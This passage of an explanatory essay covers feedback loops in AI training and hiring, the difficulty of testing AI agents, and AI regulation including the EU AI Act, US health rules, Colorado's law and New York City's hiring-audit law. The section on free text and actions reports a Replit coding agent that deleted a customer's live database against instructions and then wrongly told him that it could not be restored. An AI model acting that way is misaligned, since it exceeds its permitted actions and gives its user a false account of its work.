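After ten rounds, the first method gives an error of 10E and the second at most 1.55E. The second never exceeds about 1.65E, even with more rounds. Gerstgrasser's team found a similar contrast in language models trained on children's stories. Keeping human data prevents the runaway decline, although other researchers have shown that even a small share of poor generated text can limit how much a model gains from more data.

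Developers can therefore remedy the problem by keeping old human writing and filtering new text, while a police department cannot recover data on crimes that nobody recorded. Developers also deliberately train models on generated answers they have checked, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems.

A feedback loop in hiring may be harder to avoid. Jiannan Xu and colleagues found in 2025 that language models tend to prefer CVs they have rewritten. In simulations of 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs. If applicants respond by using the employer's model, the employer will see fewer human-written CVs.

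### Free text and actions

COMPAS produced a risk score that researchers could compare with later arrests. Advice about a quarrel has no agreed correct answer, so Cheng and her co-authors had to use another language model to judge whether each reply endorsed the user. They checked its judgments against people's, but using a model as the judge adds a source of error that ProPublica did not face.

Actions are harder still to test in advance. Robodebt applied one calculation, and anyone who knew the rule could work out whom it would wrong. An agent, a language model that carries out tasks using other software, chooses its own steps. In July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite instructions to change nothing, then wrongly told him that he could not restore it. A person reviewing its final report would have been too late to prevent the deletion.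 Bernard and Hendrix note that OpenAI began adding autonomous agents to ChatGPT in October 2026, so many more people now have software that can make such mistakes. Limits on what an agent may access can prevent some of these mistakes without anyone predicting its every step.

### Laws that answer the earlier failures

The European Union's AI Act sets duties according to how a system is used. Systems that help decide on jobs, credit or public benefits count as high-risk, as do many used by police and courts. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check training data, test accuracy, keep records and make human oversight possible. Checks on data and records would have helped expose the Dutch benefits model's use of citizenship. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such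 as medical devices.

Since February 2025, a related ban has prohibited using AI to predict, based solely on profiling or personality, whether a person will commit a crime. It does not cover forecasts about places, so it would not have stopped PredPol.

A law that regulates AI by its use is hard to apply to general models. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for rejecting job applicants can take on the developer's duties under the Act, including duties concerning training data the employer has never seen. The company that chose the risky use is then responsible, but it may be unable to meet those duties without the model developer's help.

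A 2024 US health department rule addresses the failure that Obermeyer and colleagues found. Since May 2025, it has required hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Impact Pro used age and sex, so the rule would probably have covered it. But a hospital that examined only the inputs would have missed the fault, which was in what Impact Pro was built to predict.

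Another federal rule made suppliers of electronic health records tell hospitals how they had developed and tested their predictive tools. The rule addressed untested claims like those made for Epic's sepsis model. In December 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed dropping those requirements.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. People refused a job, loan or service would have received reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and, where feasible, an appeal to a human. Robodebt's victims had no effective version of any of these. Legislators postponed the law in 2025 and replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one, due to take effect in January 2027. It keeps notices, corrections and human review but drops the general duty of care.

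Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut cannot use AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Federal policy has moved the other way. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact when they enforce civil rights laws. Private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still rely on disparate impact, but they must pay for their own investigations.

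### Do employers obey audit laws?

New York City has the longest experience with compulsory audits of hiring software. Since July 2023, employers that use such tools have had to get a yearly independent audit, publish a summary of it, and notify applicants. The auditor compares the rates at which a tool selects different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, women's impact ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

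In a study published in 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders cannot tell an employer that has no such tool from one that is ignoring the law.

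Enforcement has been weak, although Mills gives the penalties as up to $1,500 a day for each violation. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city had received only two complaints in two years. City officials had found one problem at the 32 companies they reviewed. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible violations.

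The city's law applies to software that issues a score, classification or recommendation, so an employer might argue that it doesn't cover a language model's written summary of each candidate. The audits it requires cover only race and sex, so they would not have tested Mobley's claims about age and disability.
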